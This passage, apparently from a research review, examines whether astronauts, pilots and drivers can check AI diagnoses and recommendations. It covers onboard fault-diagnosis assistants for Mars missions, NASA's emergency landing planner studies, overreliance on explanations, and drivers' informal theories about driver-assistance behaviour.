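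Traces can also help with simpler decisions if the fault involves something the crew can check. In the erasing experiment, the objects the models mentioned changed with the images. So if a display names a pedestrian on an empty road, a detection error is a reasonable first guess. AutoVLA's stated direction was also usually right, although edits to its text had little effect on its path. A driver could use it to predict where the car will go, just as a turn signal predicts a turn without causing it. Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction would be useless for this, so engineers have to test each model separately.

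The usefulness of an imperfect trace also depends on who reads it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 braking decisions is a serious error, and a program that reads the traces catches 60% of these errors but also flags 1% of sound decisions. In 100,000 decisions, it will catch 60 of the 100 errors and raise 999 false alarms. For engineers testing a fleet, finding 60 serious errors in about 1,000 reviews is an excellent result. A driver would get nearly 17 false alarms for every real one and would soon learn to ignore the alarms. When the program didn't flag a decision, the risk of a serious error would fall only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500.

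## Can a space crew check an AI's diagnosis without help from Earth?

When equipment fails on the International Space Station (ISS), specialists in Houston look at the readings, work out the cause and tell the crew what to do. A crew on its way to Mars will be too far away to rely on this help in an emergency, so NASA wants onboard software, some of it AI, to take over part of the diagnosis. The crew would then have to decide whether to trust the software's diagnosis.

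### Mission control as the auditor

The ISS flight control team has about 70 people across three daily shifts, covering 22 specialities, according to Vera (2025) in *From Space to Street*. Vera, a senior scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, estimates their combined console experience at about 660 years, which seems to include the experience of the 30 or more engineers in a supporting room. *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*, by McTigue, Panontin and colleagues, reports that controllers train for an average of two years before certification and have an average of 12 years of relevant experience.

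Flight controllers in mission control guide astronauts through procedures, catch their mistakes and advise them when a step has an unexpected result. They also monitor the station's telemetry and what its automatic systems do. So mission control already audits the onboard automation, and the crew mostly doesn't have to. When something fails, controllers ask how long they have before it does harm, what the next worst failure would be, and whether several alarms share one cause. They also look for confirming cues, the other signs that should be present if a diagnosis is right.

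Vera counts 33 incidents on Apollo spacecraft that needed urgent diagnosis, about three per mission, and an average of 1.7 a year on the ISS. At the ISS rate, a three-year Mars mission would have about five, and the chance of having none would be below 1%. The number could easily be higher, because a Mars ship will be new, like the Apollo spacecraft, which averaged about three incidents on missions of under two weeks. The ISS also averages 29 alarms a year of the class that calls for immediate action by the crew or the ground.

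### What the signal delay removes

A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are. At the greatest distance, an astronaut who asks a question waits 44 minutes for the answer, even if the engineers reply at once. Diagnosis usually takes several exchanges, because an engineer suggests a test, hears the result and suggests another. Three exchanges take 18 minutes when the planets are closest and more than two hours when they are farthest apart. The crew will also have periods with no contact with Earth.

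Controllers on Earth can still help with slow faults despite the delay. The carbon dioxide build-up described above takes about 11 hours to become serious, which is time for about 15 exchanges at the greatest distance. Vera therefore expects controllers to keep managing everything that isn't urgent. But they can't help with faults that do their damage within an hour or two. They also can't supervise any procedure live, even for a slow fault, because if an astronaut opens the wrong valve, they may not see it for 22 minutes.

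McTigue and colleagues describe the change as going "from 80+ people to 4". The four will also have worse tools than mission control. Their display space will be closer to a single laptop, and their computers can lag years or decades behind those on Earth because they have to withstand radiation. According to Vera, after the first three or four weeks the crew would need about a year to get home.

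### NASA's layers of response

The first layer of Vera's plan is automatic fault detection, isolation and recovery, software that recognises known failures and runs responses that engineers loaded in advance. For the ISS, ground controllers deal with most of what this software can't handle. Farther from Earth, the crew would take over the controllers' urgent work, using onboard tools that combine physics-based models, rule-based AI and machine learning.

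In this plan, the crew members are "sensors and hypothesis generators". They can smell smoke, hear a pump labouring or see a loose connector, and they may think of a cause that nobody programmed into the software. Their ability to inspect the spacecraft in person gives them one advantage over mission control as auditors, because controllers depend almost entirely on its instruments and what the astronauts tell them.

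Vera also lists "autonomy inhibition", the ability to stop an automatic system from acting, among the capabilities a crew will need. The Lion Air crew that landed safely the day before the fatal flight used such a switch without knowing about MCAS, but they could feel that the aircraft was out of trim. An astronaut who wants to stop software from sealing off a module may have no such evidence, and if the software is right, stopping it could kill everyone aboard. Being able to stop the software therefore makes it more important that the crew can check its diagnosis reliably.

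### Why a diagnosis is hard to check

Some diagnoses are easy to check. If the software diagnoses a clogged filter, an astronaut can take the filter out and look at it. McTigue and colleagues studied past anomalies on Apollo and the ISS to find out what makes other diagnoses hard to check. Sensors can be wrong, and they don't cover every part of the system. A single fault can set off competing alarms in several systems. Experimenting with life-support equipment to find the cause may not be safe.

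Faults can also combine. Vera notes that response procedures are "one failure deep", meaning that each is written for a single fault with everything else working. A system with 100 parts has 100 possible single failures but 4,950 possible pairs. A faulty sensor can hide any other fault or indicate one that doesn't exist. Two ammonia emergencies, one simulated and one real, illustrate this. The ISS's external cooling system uses ammonia, which is poisonous and could leak into the cabin through a heat exchanger.

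In the simulation, instructors gave a team of trainee flight controllers a series of failures, including the loss of a data unit that relayed sensor readings from the station's laboratory. The trainees didn't see why this mattered and put off restarting the unit, which left them with no way to detect poisonous gas. The instructors then added an ammonia leak. An earlier change had joined two cooling loops, so the trainees couldn't tell which loop was leaking and had to vent both. On a real station, this would have caused irreversible damage, and the crew would probably still have died.

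An onboard AI that relied on the same data unit would have been missing the same data. It could have truthfully explained that it raised no alarm because it had received no ammonia reading. A faithful explanation doesn't help if the evidence behind it is missing, so a crew checking a diagnosis has to check whether the sensors were working before examining the AI's reasoning.

On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the ISS indicated that ammonia might be entering through a heat exchanger. Software shut off ventilation, and the crew isolated themselves in the Russian part of the station. Controllers on Earth found none of the signs that would confirm a leak and traced the alarm to a false indication from a data unit. Restarting the unit cleared the alarm, and air measurements showed no ammonia.

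### An ammonia alarm on the way to Mars

*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) describes how a crew might handle a similar alarm without Houston. Once the crew is in a safe area, a language model asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or unusual noise before leaving. A separate diagnostic program ranks the possible causes. A free-flying robot already inside the sealed module then inspects the area around the heat exchanger with a camera and an ammonia sensor.

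A rough calculation shows how far the crew's observations can take them. Suppose half of all such alarms are real, and that in a real leak someone would notice a sign 80% of the time. If nobody noticed anything, the probability of a leak is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6

or about 17%. This is much lower than before, but still far too high for anyone to go back in. If the robot's sensor would miss a leak 5% of the time, a clean reading lowers the figure to about 1%. But this assumes that the robot's sensor and the station's fail independently and that the robot looked in the right place. Lopez-Francos and colleagues are careful here. In their scenario the crew doesn't treat the module as safe until it has a separate measurement of the cabin air.

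Several features of the design would help a crew audit the diagnosis. The language model handles the conversation and proposes what to investigate, but it doesn't set the probabilities or carry out repairs. The system stores each observation with its source, time and place, and it records missing readings, failed measurements and negative results separately, a distinction the trainees needed. It keeps the robot's original photographs along with a vision model's descriptions, so an astronaut can look at a picture instead of trusting its description. The crew must approve any action with serious consequences, except emergency responses approved in advance.

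The AI still influences the evidence, because it proposes which questions to ask and where to send the robot. If the true cause isn't among the listed hypotheses, the AI may never propose the question that would reveal it. The crew would then have to think of the missing hypothesis themselves, as expected in Vera's plan. Lopez-Francos and colleagues have built a prototype and run the ammonia scenario from start to finish, with a wheeled robot, invented telemetry and a simulated ammonia reading. This shows that the parts work together, but there are no results yet on whether people diagnose faults better with the prototype.

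### Daphne in the laboratory

Most of the evidence from experiments with people comes from tests of Daphne, an assistant that Daniel Selva's group at Texas A&M University began developing in 2018. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) explains that Daphne receives telemetry from a simulated life-support system. Daphne also has a knowledge graph, a database of several hundred linked entries on components, their known anomalies and the procedures that fix them. If carbon dioxide rises and oxygen falls, for example, Daphne looks for an anomaly that matches that pattern. Its reasons are therefore much easier to trace than those of a large neural network.

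Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022) report the first laboratory experiment in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*. Twelve people with backgrounds in science or engineering and an average age of 25 each completed two sessions in a virtual model of a NASA habitat, one with Daphne and one without. They had to resolve five anomalies per session.

| Average per session | With Daphne | Without Daphne | p-value |
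|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of 5 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness (self-rated) | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.052 |

The same people took part in both sessions, so differences in ability between people can't explain the improvement. If the p-value comes from a paired t-test, the usual choice for this design, the gain of 1.4 anomalies is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the participants' individual gains, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.2 anomalies. This is a large effect, though a sample of 12 is too small to estimate it precisely. The change in situation awareness was not statistically significant.

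The experiment doesn't show that people could check Daphne's diagnoses. Selva said in a podcast interview (TWiT, *This Week in Space 175 Transcript*, 2025) that Daphne nearly always gave the right answer in these trials. A participant would therefore have done very well by copying every answer, and carefully verifying each diagnosis would have taken extra time for almost no benefit.

### Daphne in NASA's habitat

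The group then took Daphne to the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews of four live in isolation for 45 days. These crews included engineers, pilots and nurses. Each person first worked alone on six anomalies, three with Daphne and three without. The crew then worked together on six anomalies that were more complex, three of them with Daphne. After the first mission, which ended in December 2021, Selva and colleagues reported that all results so far, from the laboratory and the habitat, showed significant improvements with Daphne.

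Texas A&M Engineering reports, however, that over the whole campaign Daphne had no significant effect on how long the HERA participants took to resolve anomalies. That account mentions eight crews of four, but Josan (2024), in *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy*, gives 16 participants. The lower number is probably right, since *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* reports four missions in that HERA campaign. With so few people, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

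Selva suspects that the difference is partly due to the reference documents people had when they worked without Daphne. They had a manual of about 10 pages in the laboratory and a one-page emergency chart in HERA. The chart, based on those used on the ISS, lists each anomaly's signature next to its cause and procedure. For a familiar fault, reading it may be faster than consulting an assistant. The HERA crews also had weeks to learn the equipment, whereas the students had a couple of hours. Selva thinks an assistant would help more with complex or unknown anomalies, which is plausible, but these trials did not establish it.

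The chart is also useful for an audit, because an astronaut can check Daphne's diagnosis against it in seconds using readings from the instrument panel. This check covers only the anomalies on the chart. It also isn't fully independent, because the group built Daphne's knowledge graph largely from procedures used in HERA, so a mistake in a procedure could appear in both the graph and the chart.

*Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, by Dutta, Josan and colleagues, reports that the team dropped Daphne's spoken interface for the HERA campaign. Speech recognition got worse in the habitat, probably because of echoes, and people needed their hands free while they handled equipment. The first version of Daphne also couldn't use information from the crew. An astronaut who saw that a filter was clean had no way to add that fact to the diagnosis, so the crew could not act as the sensors Vera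 has in mind. The team planned a version that would prompt the crew for such observations when two causes fitted the telemetry equally well.

Trust varied a good deal between people. The average trust score on a standard questionnaire was 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 for individual sessions in HERA and 30.6 for group sessions, differences small enough to be due to chance. Selva recalled that a couple of airline pilots in HERA were more reluctant than others to use Daphne. At least one of them was the mission's commander, and Selva thought they felt responsible and wanted to keep control. Daphne was nearly always right, so this caution could only slow them down, though it would have looked better if Daphne had made mistakes.

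### Trust and accuracy

The group next asked whether explanations change how people use Daphne. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* that explanations may help establish trust and make crews more likely to follow the agent's recommendations. This is a reasonable aim if the recommendations are good, but a crew auditing the agent needs explanations that also make bad recommendations easier to reject.

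Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, tested this by assigning 30 people to three groups, whose AI agents had high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone completed one session with explanations and one without. With explanations, people diagnosed more successfully, trusted the agent more, and reported better situation awareness and more confidence in their answers. The agent's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust in it.

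At face value this is an uncomfortable result, because an explanation increased trust and being right did not. But the experiment was much better at detecting the first effect than the second. All 30 people experienced both kinds of session, so each served as their own comparison. With 30 pairs, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about half a standard deviation. Accuracy differed only between groups of about ten people. Comparing two groups of that size gives the same 80% chance only if the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations, and a difference of half a standard deviation would go undetected about four times in five. (Averaging each person's two ratings would help a little.)

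Trust scores in the earlier trials had a standard deviation of about 10 to 12 points, around averages of 26 to 31. If the 2025 study used the same questionnaire, it could reliably detect a difference only if people rated the accurate agent about 13 to 16 points higher than the inaccurate one. So it could not have ruled out a fairly large effect of accuracy on trust. Selva told TWiT that in later studies, where the group varied the accuracy, trust rose and fell depending on whether Daphne was right. That account and the 2025 result can both be true, because a person's trust may fall after a mistake and recover before the questionnaire at the end.

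Still, a crew shouldn't have to rely on a difference too small to detect with 30 people. People should quickly lose trust in an agent that is often wrong, and there is no good evidence here that they did.

The better performance with explanations doesn't settle the matter either, since simple obedience could produce it. Imagine a crew that diagnoses 40% of anomalies correctly on its own and follows an agent at random, without regard to whether it is right:

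| Accuracy of the agent | Correct when following 70% of the time | Correct when following 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 76% |
| 30% | 33% | 31% |

If explanations make crews follow the agent 90% of the time instead of 70%, the crew with the good agent improves by 8 percentage points without checking anything. The crew with the bad agent does slightly worse. An average over all the groups can hide this. The most useful test for an audit would look only at cases where the agent was wrong and measure whether people rejected its diagnosis more often when they had seen the explanation.

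### When the diagnosis is uncertain

A later experiment gives more support to explanations. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, compared basic explanations, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, with advanced ones, which gave numbers and a detailed justification. Each participant used both, on a mixture of anomalies with clear and unclear causes. Participants did worse when the cause was unclear, but the advanced explanations were especially helpful in those cases.

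This makes sense if the detail gives people something to check. An astronaut told only "clogged filter likely" can do little but accept or reject the diagnosis. One told that there is a 55% chance of a clogged filter and a 45% chance of a faulty sensor, with the readings that support each, has a reason to inspect the filter. But the advanced explanations differed from the basic ones in both their numbers and their justifications, so the experiment can't show which helped. An agent that admits uncertainty also warns the crew to be careful. A confident wrong diagnosis is more dangerous because it lacks that warning. The experiment varied how uncertain the diagnosis was, so it isn't evidence that more detail protects a crew when the agent is confident and wrong.

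All the Daphne studies compare versions of an assistant or an assistant with none, and none compares an assistant with mission control. OeWF's *Staying Alive!* (2024) describes an experiment that included that comparison during AMADEE-24, a simulated Mars mission. The crew maintained and repaired a simulated photobioreactor, a tank that grows microorganisms with light, under four conditions that included no support, an AI chatbot and contact with a mission support centre. Such an experiment could measure how much checking a crew loses when an AI replaces the people on the ground.

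### What crews say they want

Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, sent a survey to 123 people and received 25 replies, mostly from astronauts or analog astronauts (people who live in simulated missions such as HERA). No respondent favoured letting AI make decisions fully autonomously. They preferred an assistant under human supervision, valued explanations highly, and considered an always-available override essential. They accepted very little risk in life support and navigation, but more in scientific experiments.

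Even a unanimous answer from 25 people leaves some doubt. With a random sample of that size, up to about 11% of a large population could favour full autonomy and the survey could still plausibly have found nobody who did. This sample wasn't random, because four in five of those invited didn't reply. All 25 respondents also wanted to help develop and train the AI systems they would use, which may partly reflect who chose to answer a survey about AI.

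Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson found similar caution when they interviewed three astronauts and 12 other spaceflight specialists for *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*. One engineer wanted AI assistants to work "ten times out of ten". An instructor saw no reason for a spacewalker at the ISS to consult an AI when a trusted colleague in mission control could answer immediately. On Mars, that answer could take 44 minutes, and the interviewees agreed that an assistant there would have to work without a connection to Earth.

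These preferences don't show how well a crew would use an override or an explanation in an emergency. But wanting to take part in training is sensible. Flight controllers learn from years of simulated failures where their systems can be misleading. Astronauts who had watched an AI misdiagnose a hundred simulated faults before launch would have a similar basis for doubting it in an emergency.

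## Do explanations help pilots and drivers under time pressure?

Even a faithful, timely explanation may not improve a decision, because that depends on how the person uses it. Some experimenters ask people how much they trust a system, while others record whether people check its advice or score their decisions, and the results can conflict. If reading explanations makes pilots trust a system more and check it less, they save time when its advice is right but are more likely to miss its errors.

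Much of the research with pilots is about diverting to another airport. The NASA experiments, which are described first, used conventional planning software that calculates risk from weather, runway and aircraft data. The evidence on cars comes from simulators and interviews.

### NASA's Emergency Landing Planner

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner searches for a runway and a safe route after damage, bad weather or another emergency. In an early simulator study, many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and wind. Those who chose a poor diversion with a longer runway tended to have fatal crashes. The planner had calculated the risks, but its displays did not show them clearly.

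Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, therefore added the planner's reasoning in steps. Twelve commercial pilots each worked through six emergencies on slides, with no time limit. For each emergency, they rated the safety of several possible diversions and ranked them. At the "control" level, they had weather, runway and airport data but no assessment from the planner. At the "value" level, they also saw the planner's estimate of the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 34%. The "logic" level added the reasons, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing. Lyons and colleagues published a short account of this work in 2016.

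Pilots trusted the planner significantly more at the logic level than at the control level, and all 12 preferred having the reasons. But at the control level the planner listed the diversions in random order without evaluating them, so pilots had little basis for trusting it. Part of the increase in trust may come from seeing the planner evaluate the diversions at all, rather than from the reasons.

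In half the emergencies, the pilots knew something that the planner did not, for example, that a passenger was seriously ill. A good explanation should make this gap easier to notice. The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last row compares each pilot with the combined ranking of all the pilots.

| Average rank correlation | Control | Value | Logic |
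|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner, same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| With the planner, planner missing a fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| With the other pilots, planner missing a fact | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

When the planner lacked a relevant fact, pilots who read its reasons seemed to agree more with its ranking and less with each other's. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing. The pattern is worrying, but each figure for these emergencies rests on only about a dozen rankings, and the change in agreement with the planner was not statistically significant. Agreeing more with the planner wasn't necessarily a mistake either, because its reasons could still apply. A strong crosswind, for example, is just as dangerous with a sick passenger aboard, and one pilot said the reasons helped him catch something he would have missed. The researchers would have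 needed an independent standard for the best airport to tell good influence from bad.

### The same planner with six aircraft to land

In a simulation study by Dao (2015), pilots found a NASA emergency-landing recommender effective under a high workload but wanted better explanations. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues then tested explanations under time pressure in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. Their planner used the same landing algorithm as the Emergency Landing Planner. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators, rather than crew members, supporting airliners flown by reduced crews. This job doesn't exist yet. In each of six scenarios, they had to divert six aircraft. The planner always recommended a runway. In some scenarios it also gave the percentage chance of a successful first landing, and in others it gave both this percentage and its reasons.

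The best option had an 80% to 100% chance of success for half of the aircraft and a 40% to 65% chance for the rest. The researchers recorded whether pilots "verified" each recommendation by opening the airport's weather broadcast or approach chart, and whether they "explored" other airports.

With only a recommendation, pilots verified it 61% to 65% of the time. Once they saw a percentage, with or without reasons, they verified 28% to 34% of the low-risk recommendations and 41% to 44% of the high-risk ones. Exploration fell only for low-risk aircraft:

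| Explored other airports | Recommendation only | With percentage | With percentage and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Pilots trusted the planner most when it gave reasons, but the reasons had almost no effect on checking beyond that of the percentage. Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons played little or no role in checking. They also claim in the abstract that pilots agreed more with the planner when it explained more, but the effect was not statistically significant. Pilots already accepted between 73% and 95% of the recommendations, so there was little room for an increase.

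Pilots with six aircraft to land were arguably sensible to check less, since they spent less effort on the safe ones and kept looking for better options for the dangerous ones. This works as long as the percentages are right. In this experiment the planner's first choice was always the best it could find, so pilots never saw a recommendation they should have rejected. If the planner had occasionally rated a dangerous runway as safe, the share of these errors that nobody checked would have risen from about 38% to about 70%.

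The pilots complained mainly about the effort of checking the planner's recommendations. They had to go through several menus to find the weather and the charts, and many wanted the planner to display both next to each one.

### Why an explanation can reduce checking

Overreliance can result from a reasonable response to the cost of checking. Suppose a pilot thinks the advice is wrong with probability *e*. A check would catch a fraction *d* of the errors, following wrong advice would cost *L*, and checking costs *C* in time and attention. Checking is worthwhile if

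*e* × *d* × *L* > *C*

An explanation can make a pilot more or less likely to check an AI's recommendation. Suppose the pilot expects one recommendation in 20 to be wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and a mistake does 100 units of harm. The expected benefit of checking is then 4 units. If the time and effort of going through the menus are equivalent to 5 units of harm, the pilot will skip the check. An explanation that names the deciding fact, such as the crosswind on one runway, might reduce that burden to 1 unit and make the check worthwhile. But if seeing an explanation convinces the pilot that only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, the expected benefit falls to 0.8 units, and the pilot will skip even the easier check.

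Pilots in an emergency have to decide where to direct their attention, even though they don't do this sum. Time pressure raises *C*, because a second used for one check can't be used for anything else. Reading an explanation also takes effort, so a busy person may take its presence as a sign of the AI's competence without examining it.

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) cites two findings that fit this account. Eiband and colleagues found that "placebic" explanations, which sound like justifications but convey no information, can affect trust about as much as real ones. Lai and colleagues found that stating a system's accuracy increased trust even when the stated accuracy was only 50%.

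Spillner and colleagues' own experiment found partly the opposite. They asked 80 people online whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them predictions from a fake AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also got a plausible explanation, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer of these people followed the AI, and they were more critical of its performance, but they reported trusting it more. The trust result comes from only the 31 people who finished the questionnaire. By chance, the group with explanations had also been better at the task before seeing any advice (70% correct against 63%), which may be why fewer of them followed the AI. The experiment involved neither vehicles nor time pressure, but it does show that people can report more trust in a system without relying on it more.

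The best evidence against the pessimistic view comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who showed that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking the advice easier than redoing the task. A pilot told "Pueblo is the only airport within range whose crosswind is below your limit" knows which few numbers to look up, while one told "Divert to Pueblo because it is the best overall option" has to repeat the comparison. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this result in *Beyond Recommendations* but note doubts about how often the condition holds in real applications. They report that explanations easily produce blind trust, even among experts, apparently because people don't engage with them.

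Designers have tried to force people to engage, for example by withholding a recommendation until the user has made a first decision. Zhang and colleagues say this works but makes the system less pleasant to use. It also gives people no help with that first decision, a serious drawback in an emergency. In several studies, stating the model's confidence helped people rely on the model more appropriately. But the stated confidence has to match how often the model is right, and models can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

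### Starting before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues tested a way to get pilots thinking for themselves without slowing them down. Their study with 32 professional pilots compared four versions of a diversion aid. The baseline version showed airport data without AI. The "recommendation" version added up to three suggested airports once the pilot had entered the type of emergency. It also coloured table entries yellow when an airport barely met a criterion and red when it failed one, which showed pilots how the AI had evaluated each airport. The "continuous support" version highlighted possible problems at surrounding airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight and adjusted the highlights if an emergency occurred, but it never recommended an airport. The last version combined continuous support with recommendations.

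The researchers expected continuous support alone to reduce overreliance but slow decisions down. They report that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system and that pilots accepted it better than recommendations. Pilots decided faster when they had both. The researchers set out to measure overreliance, but they don't list a reduction in it among the main benefits. They also found that the support for pilots' own reasoning could be disrupted.

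Pilots gain speed because they do some of the reading and judging before the time budget starts to run. For example, they may already know that the nearest runway is wet. They can also compare the recommendation with their own plan, which Bainbridge thought people who only monitor a system would lack. The comparison isn't fully independent, though. If the highlights and the recommendations draw on the same outdated weather report, they will match and both be wrong.

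The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built a similar aid, the Intelligent Pilot Assistance System, in its four-year LOKI project. The system suggests alternate routes and diversion airports during time-critical events. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, pilots wanted to know why the system made a recommendation and what its limitations were, so that they could check the advice against their own experience. The article does not report whether this information improved their decisions. Knowing the limitations could be particularly valuable, because pilots could then anticipate errors. For example, the reasons for a single recommendation don't show that the system has no information about the passengers.

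### What a car should say, and when

A car can tell its driver what it is doing ("braking") or why ("pedestrian ahead"). The driver can already feel the braking, so the first message adds little, while the second gives them something to look for and check. Earlier research cited in *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) found that explaining why a car acts can improve understanding and trust more than only describing the action.

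Better understanding doesn't guarantee a faster response. Sadler and colleagues describe a framework by Chen and colleagues in which an operator under time pressure may need only the system's proposed action and the expected result. Giving the reasons as well could do harm by delaying the decision. A driver can still use explanations on a quiet road to learn how the car behaves, and then do without them when something goes wrong.

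Hamid and colleagues also cite evidence that the timing of an explanation changes how people evaluate automated driving. Timing matters more directly to a driver who may want to stop a manoeuvre. "Changing lanes to pass a slow lorry" takes about 3 seconds to say. If the driver needs another 2 seconds to look in the mirror and decide, the car has to start speaking at least 5 seconds before it changes lanes. A message after the manoeuvre can still correct the driver's understanding, but it comes too late to change what the car does. A car can give early warning of an overtaking manoeuvre it has planned, but not of an emergency stop.

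Hamid and colleagues tested when a car should speak. Their 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, wore virtual reality headsets and rode as passengers in a simulated fully automated car. They watched the road, used a phone in short bursts or watched a video on the phone. One version of the car spoke as soon as each event began. The selective version spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, as the researchers had decided in advance for each event. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, first for the car that always spoke and then for the selective one.

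| Event | Selective car | Felt interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Work zone | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Mild slowdown | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |
| Blocked drop-off point | 20 seconds later | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Later arrival time | 20 seconds later | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
| Emergency vehicle | At once | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |

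Waiting made messages less disruptive without significantly reducing their usefulness. Silence was even less disruptive, but people found it less useful. Average trust in the two cars was nearly the same, at 4.95 and 4.96. People tended to prefer the selective car if they already trusted automated vehicles, and the one that always spoke if they didn't.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution about ratings of this kind, which evidently depend partly on the other messages people hear. Both cars played the same recording at the same moment, but people found it more disruptive in the selective car, perhaps because they had got used to quiet. This effect is about as large as the selective car's advantage in how appropriate people found its communication (5.09 against 4.50).

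Hamid and colleagues studied passengers, who have no driving to do, so they measured comfort and opinion. Their results don't show what would help a driver act safely. At the pedestrian crossing, for example, the researchers chose to give no message because a passenger watching the road can see the pedestrian. But a supervising driver also needs to know whether the car has detected the pedestrian, because if it hasn't, the driver must brake. Even as a passenger, one participant wanted to hear about the emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too."

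A car can also communicate through the steering wheel, which takes no time to read. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people drove a simulator in which the automation failed silently in every automated run and steered towards a motorcyclist. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel, so the driver could feel which way the automation was steering. In the other, the automation gave way when the driver applied more than a small force. Drivers who struggled harder against the wheel tended to feel that the car understood them less. They disliked resistance to their steering but liked gentle guidance that matched their intentions. A force on the wheel shows what the car is about to do but not why. The experiment measured how much control drivers felt they had and did not compare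 steering feedback with spoken explanations.

### What drivers believe without explanations

When a car does something odd without giving a reason, its driver usually invents an informal explanation, which researchers call a "folk theory". Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*. Twelve drove Teslas, and ten of these used a test version of Tesla's self-driving software.

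One Tesla driver thought too many cars and pedestrians overwhelmed the system. A Polestar driver thought his car's system needed other traffic to stay calibrated and stopped working on empty roads in Montana. Both theories could be true because the two cars have different software. Another driver concluded that his car would avoid only things that looked like traffic cones.

Drivers used such theories to decide where to switch the system off. Even a false theory can help with this. Someone who believes that crowds overwhelm the car will take over near a busy boardwalk, which is wise whatever the real cause of the car's trouble there. But a false theory can also lead a driver to trust the car where it is unreliable. If the car struggles with low sun, the same driver may leave the system on along an empty road at dusk.

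Drivers have difficulty testing their own theories about why a car behaves as it does. Several drivers described "phantom braking", in which the car slows sharply for no visible reason. One suspected that the shadows of overpasses caused it. She could compare sunny days with cloudy ones, but phantom braking may be too rare for this to tell her much. If the car brakes at one sunny overpass in 50, and shadows have no effect, there is still a 36% chance that it won't brake at any of 50 overpasses on cloudy days. A software update could also change the car's behaviour before she had finished. Another driver noticed that the braking came in bouts but could not work out what triggered it.

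Some drivers responded by never relaxing. One said he was always "a 100th of a second away from grabbing it" and that it was exhausting. Only one of the 16 had used the car's button for sending recordings to the manufacturer's engineers, and he never learned what happened to the recordings. So even drivers who had seen many failures had no way to find out whether their theories were right.

Interviews with sixteen volunteers can't show how common each theory is, and newer software may have fixed some of the faults. The interviews do show that drivers who aren't given explanations come up with their own for why the car acts as it does, and use them to supervise it.

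### Drivers who have to explain the AI

Professional drivers sometimes have to explain a system they can't inspect. Shucle, a South Korean service run by Hyundai, carries several passengers in one vehicle, and an automatic system decides whom to pick up, in what order and by which route. The driver has little access to the reasons for these decisions but has to carry them out, and passengers ask the driver why when a detour makes them late.

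Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 of these drivers when the service had been running for about one and a half to two years. The drivers made up explanations from experience and whatever clues they had. One would tell passengers that another rider had joined, and another that a shared service has to adjust its routes. A third would say "this is set as the most efficient route overall."

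Drivers have better evidence for some of these explanations than for others. If a new pickup appears just before the route changes, the driver has good evidence that the pickup caused the detour. But no driver could compare every possible route, so a driver who says the route is efficient is repeating what the system is supposed to do. Passengers hear both explanations in the same confident tone. They also rate the drivers, so a calming explanation helps the driver whether or not it is true. The language model that narrated a simulated taxi's driving was in a similar position.

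Sohn and colleagues warn that drivers' explanations may differ from the system's actual logic. The explanations also aren't recorded in the system, so its engineers don't learn which decisions needed explaining. In this setting, the consequences are mostly late arrivals and annoyed passengers. In an emergency, a captain who improvised an explanation of an automatic system could lead the rest of the crew to look for the wrong fault.

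### When explanations improved decisions

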